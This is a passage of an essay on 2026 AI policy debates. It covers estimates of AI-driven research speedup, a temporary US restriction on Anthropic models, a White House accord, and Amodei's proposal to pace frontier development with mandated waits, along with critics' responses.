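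The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's estimate. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). METR found that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If both the 26% and the 1.9 figures are right, Claude must also have helped with the work that people led, or something else, such as more computing power, must explain part of the speedup.

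Google's account then changed. In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. He may have had newer results, or been using the term for any help AI gives its developers. Either way, Google's October finding is weak evidence that the effect is absent across the industry.

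Politicians have started to use the idea as well. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said in November that AI might not need "unlimited" self-improvement. He wanted America to race China but regulate frontier models as it does nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, according to Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*. Sacks and Zuckerberg treated the race as a reason to avoid such rules, so the race alone doesn't settle whether to regulate frontier models.

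### What the government did

The Trump administration's actions fit poorly with its objections to control over frontier models. In June 2026, US authorities made Anthropic block access to its Mythos and Fable models on national security grounds, according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026). Mythos could search large amounts of code for unknown security weaknesses and link them. The European Union had been negotiating access for its cybersecurity agency.

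Accounts of the restriction differ. Kahn describes a temporary limit on foreign access to Fable 5. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) writes that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too. In both accounts, officials treated a commercial model as dangerous enough to justify intervention.

An official could defend the order and still oppose a permanent regulator by arguing that emergencies justify occasional action rather than a routine approval process. But the order is hard to reconcile with the complaint that approval is intolerably slow. That same month, Anthropic had proposed giving the government standing authority to block models that failed independent safety tests. Under that proposal, a company would at least know which test it had to pass. The restriction lasted twenty days,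 most of the month that Zuckerberg said America must not lose.

The White House softened its tone in September without accepting a new law. On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and that Trump described it as "morally binding". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

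The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". Thirteen months earlier, Sriram Krishnan had called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". The new term would make it awkward for the administration to argue that the technology has stalled, but it isn't evidence that anyone in the White House had changed their forecast.

### Amodei's second essay

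Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlining a law with five parts: risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier. Under this law, the government could stop a company from training a model as well as from releasing one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, thinks this comes close to requiring a licence to train.

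In September Amodei had suggested pacing development either by limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities or by blocking models that became too capable for their safeguards. He now preferred the second option, which should trouble sceptics less because it would take effect only if models became that capable.

The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has begun with 14 days. Anthropic also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. These steps partly answer Sacks's dare. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors didn't seem to think the sacrifice was large.

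Some people who fear AI considered 14 days absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour. He supposes that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. On that assumption, the waiting periods would add up to

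6 × 14 = 84 days

or 12 weeks. The proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for. Even that is probably too generous, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

The AI Futures Project objected to the plan's reliance on domestic action. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants a pause as soon as possible and an attempt to negotiate with Beijing. Lifland and Sacks agree that China limits what America can do alone, but draw opposite conclusions.

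OpenAI's leaders published an essay hours after Amodei's. They proposed shared limits on the capability of superintelligence but, as Parekh notes, gave the government no role in enforcing them. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Who changed their mind?

Amodei is the clearest case of a changed position. He called SB 1047 premature in 2024, but by September 2026 he was asking for a slowdown. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reported that he called the growth a "warning sign", and the accompanying interview was about how he had failed to appreciate how fast AI would progress. His company still made its money from better models, so the change was at least partly against his interests, though rules that applied equally to his competitors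 would limit the harm to his company.

Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan and a Trump ally, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. This was a break with Trump, but Rogers was also running in a swing state while the public was growing uneasy about AI, so his statement is weaker evidence that he changed his mind than it would have been after the election.

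Many others changed their forecasts without clearly changing the policies they supported. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Forecasters who already favoured strict rules had no reason to change their positions when their predicted dates moved closer.

Prominent supporters of regulation who dropped their support because of the evidence are much harder to find. The evidence of 2026 pointed mostly towards faster progress, so it challenged opponents who had relied on a slowdown and largely didn't challenge supporters who had relied on rapid progress. If models had stalled for a year, Amodei and the staff who signed the July letter would have been in Sacks's position. The difference therefore doesn't show that supporters are more stubborn or more often right.
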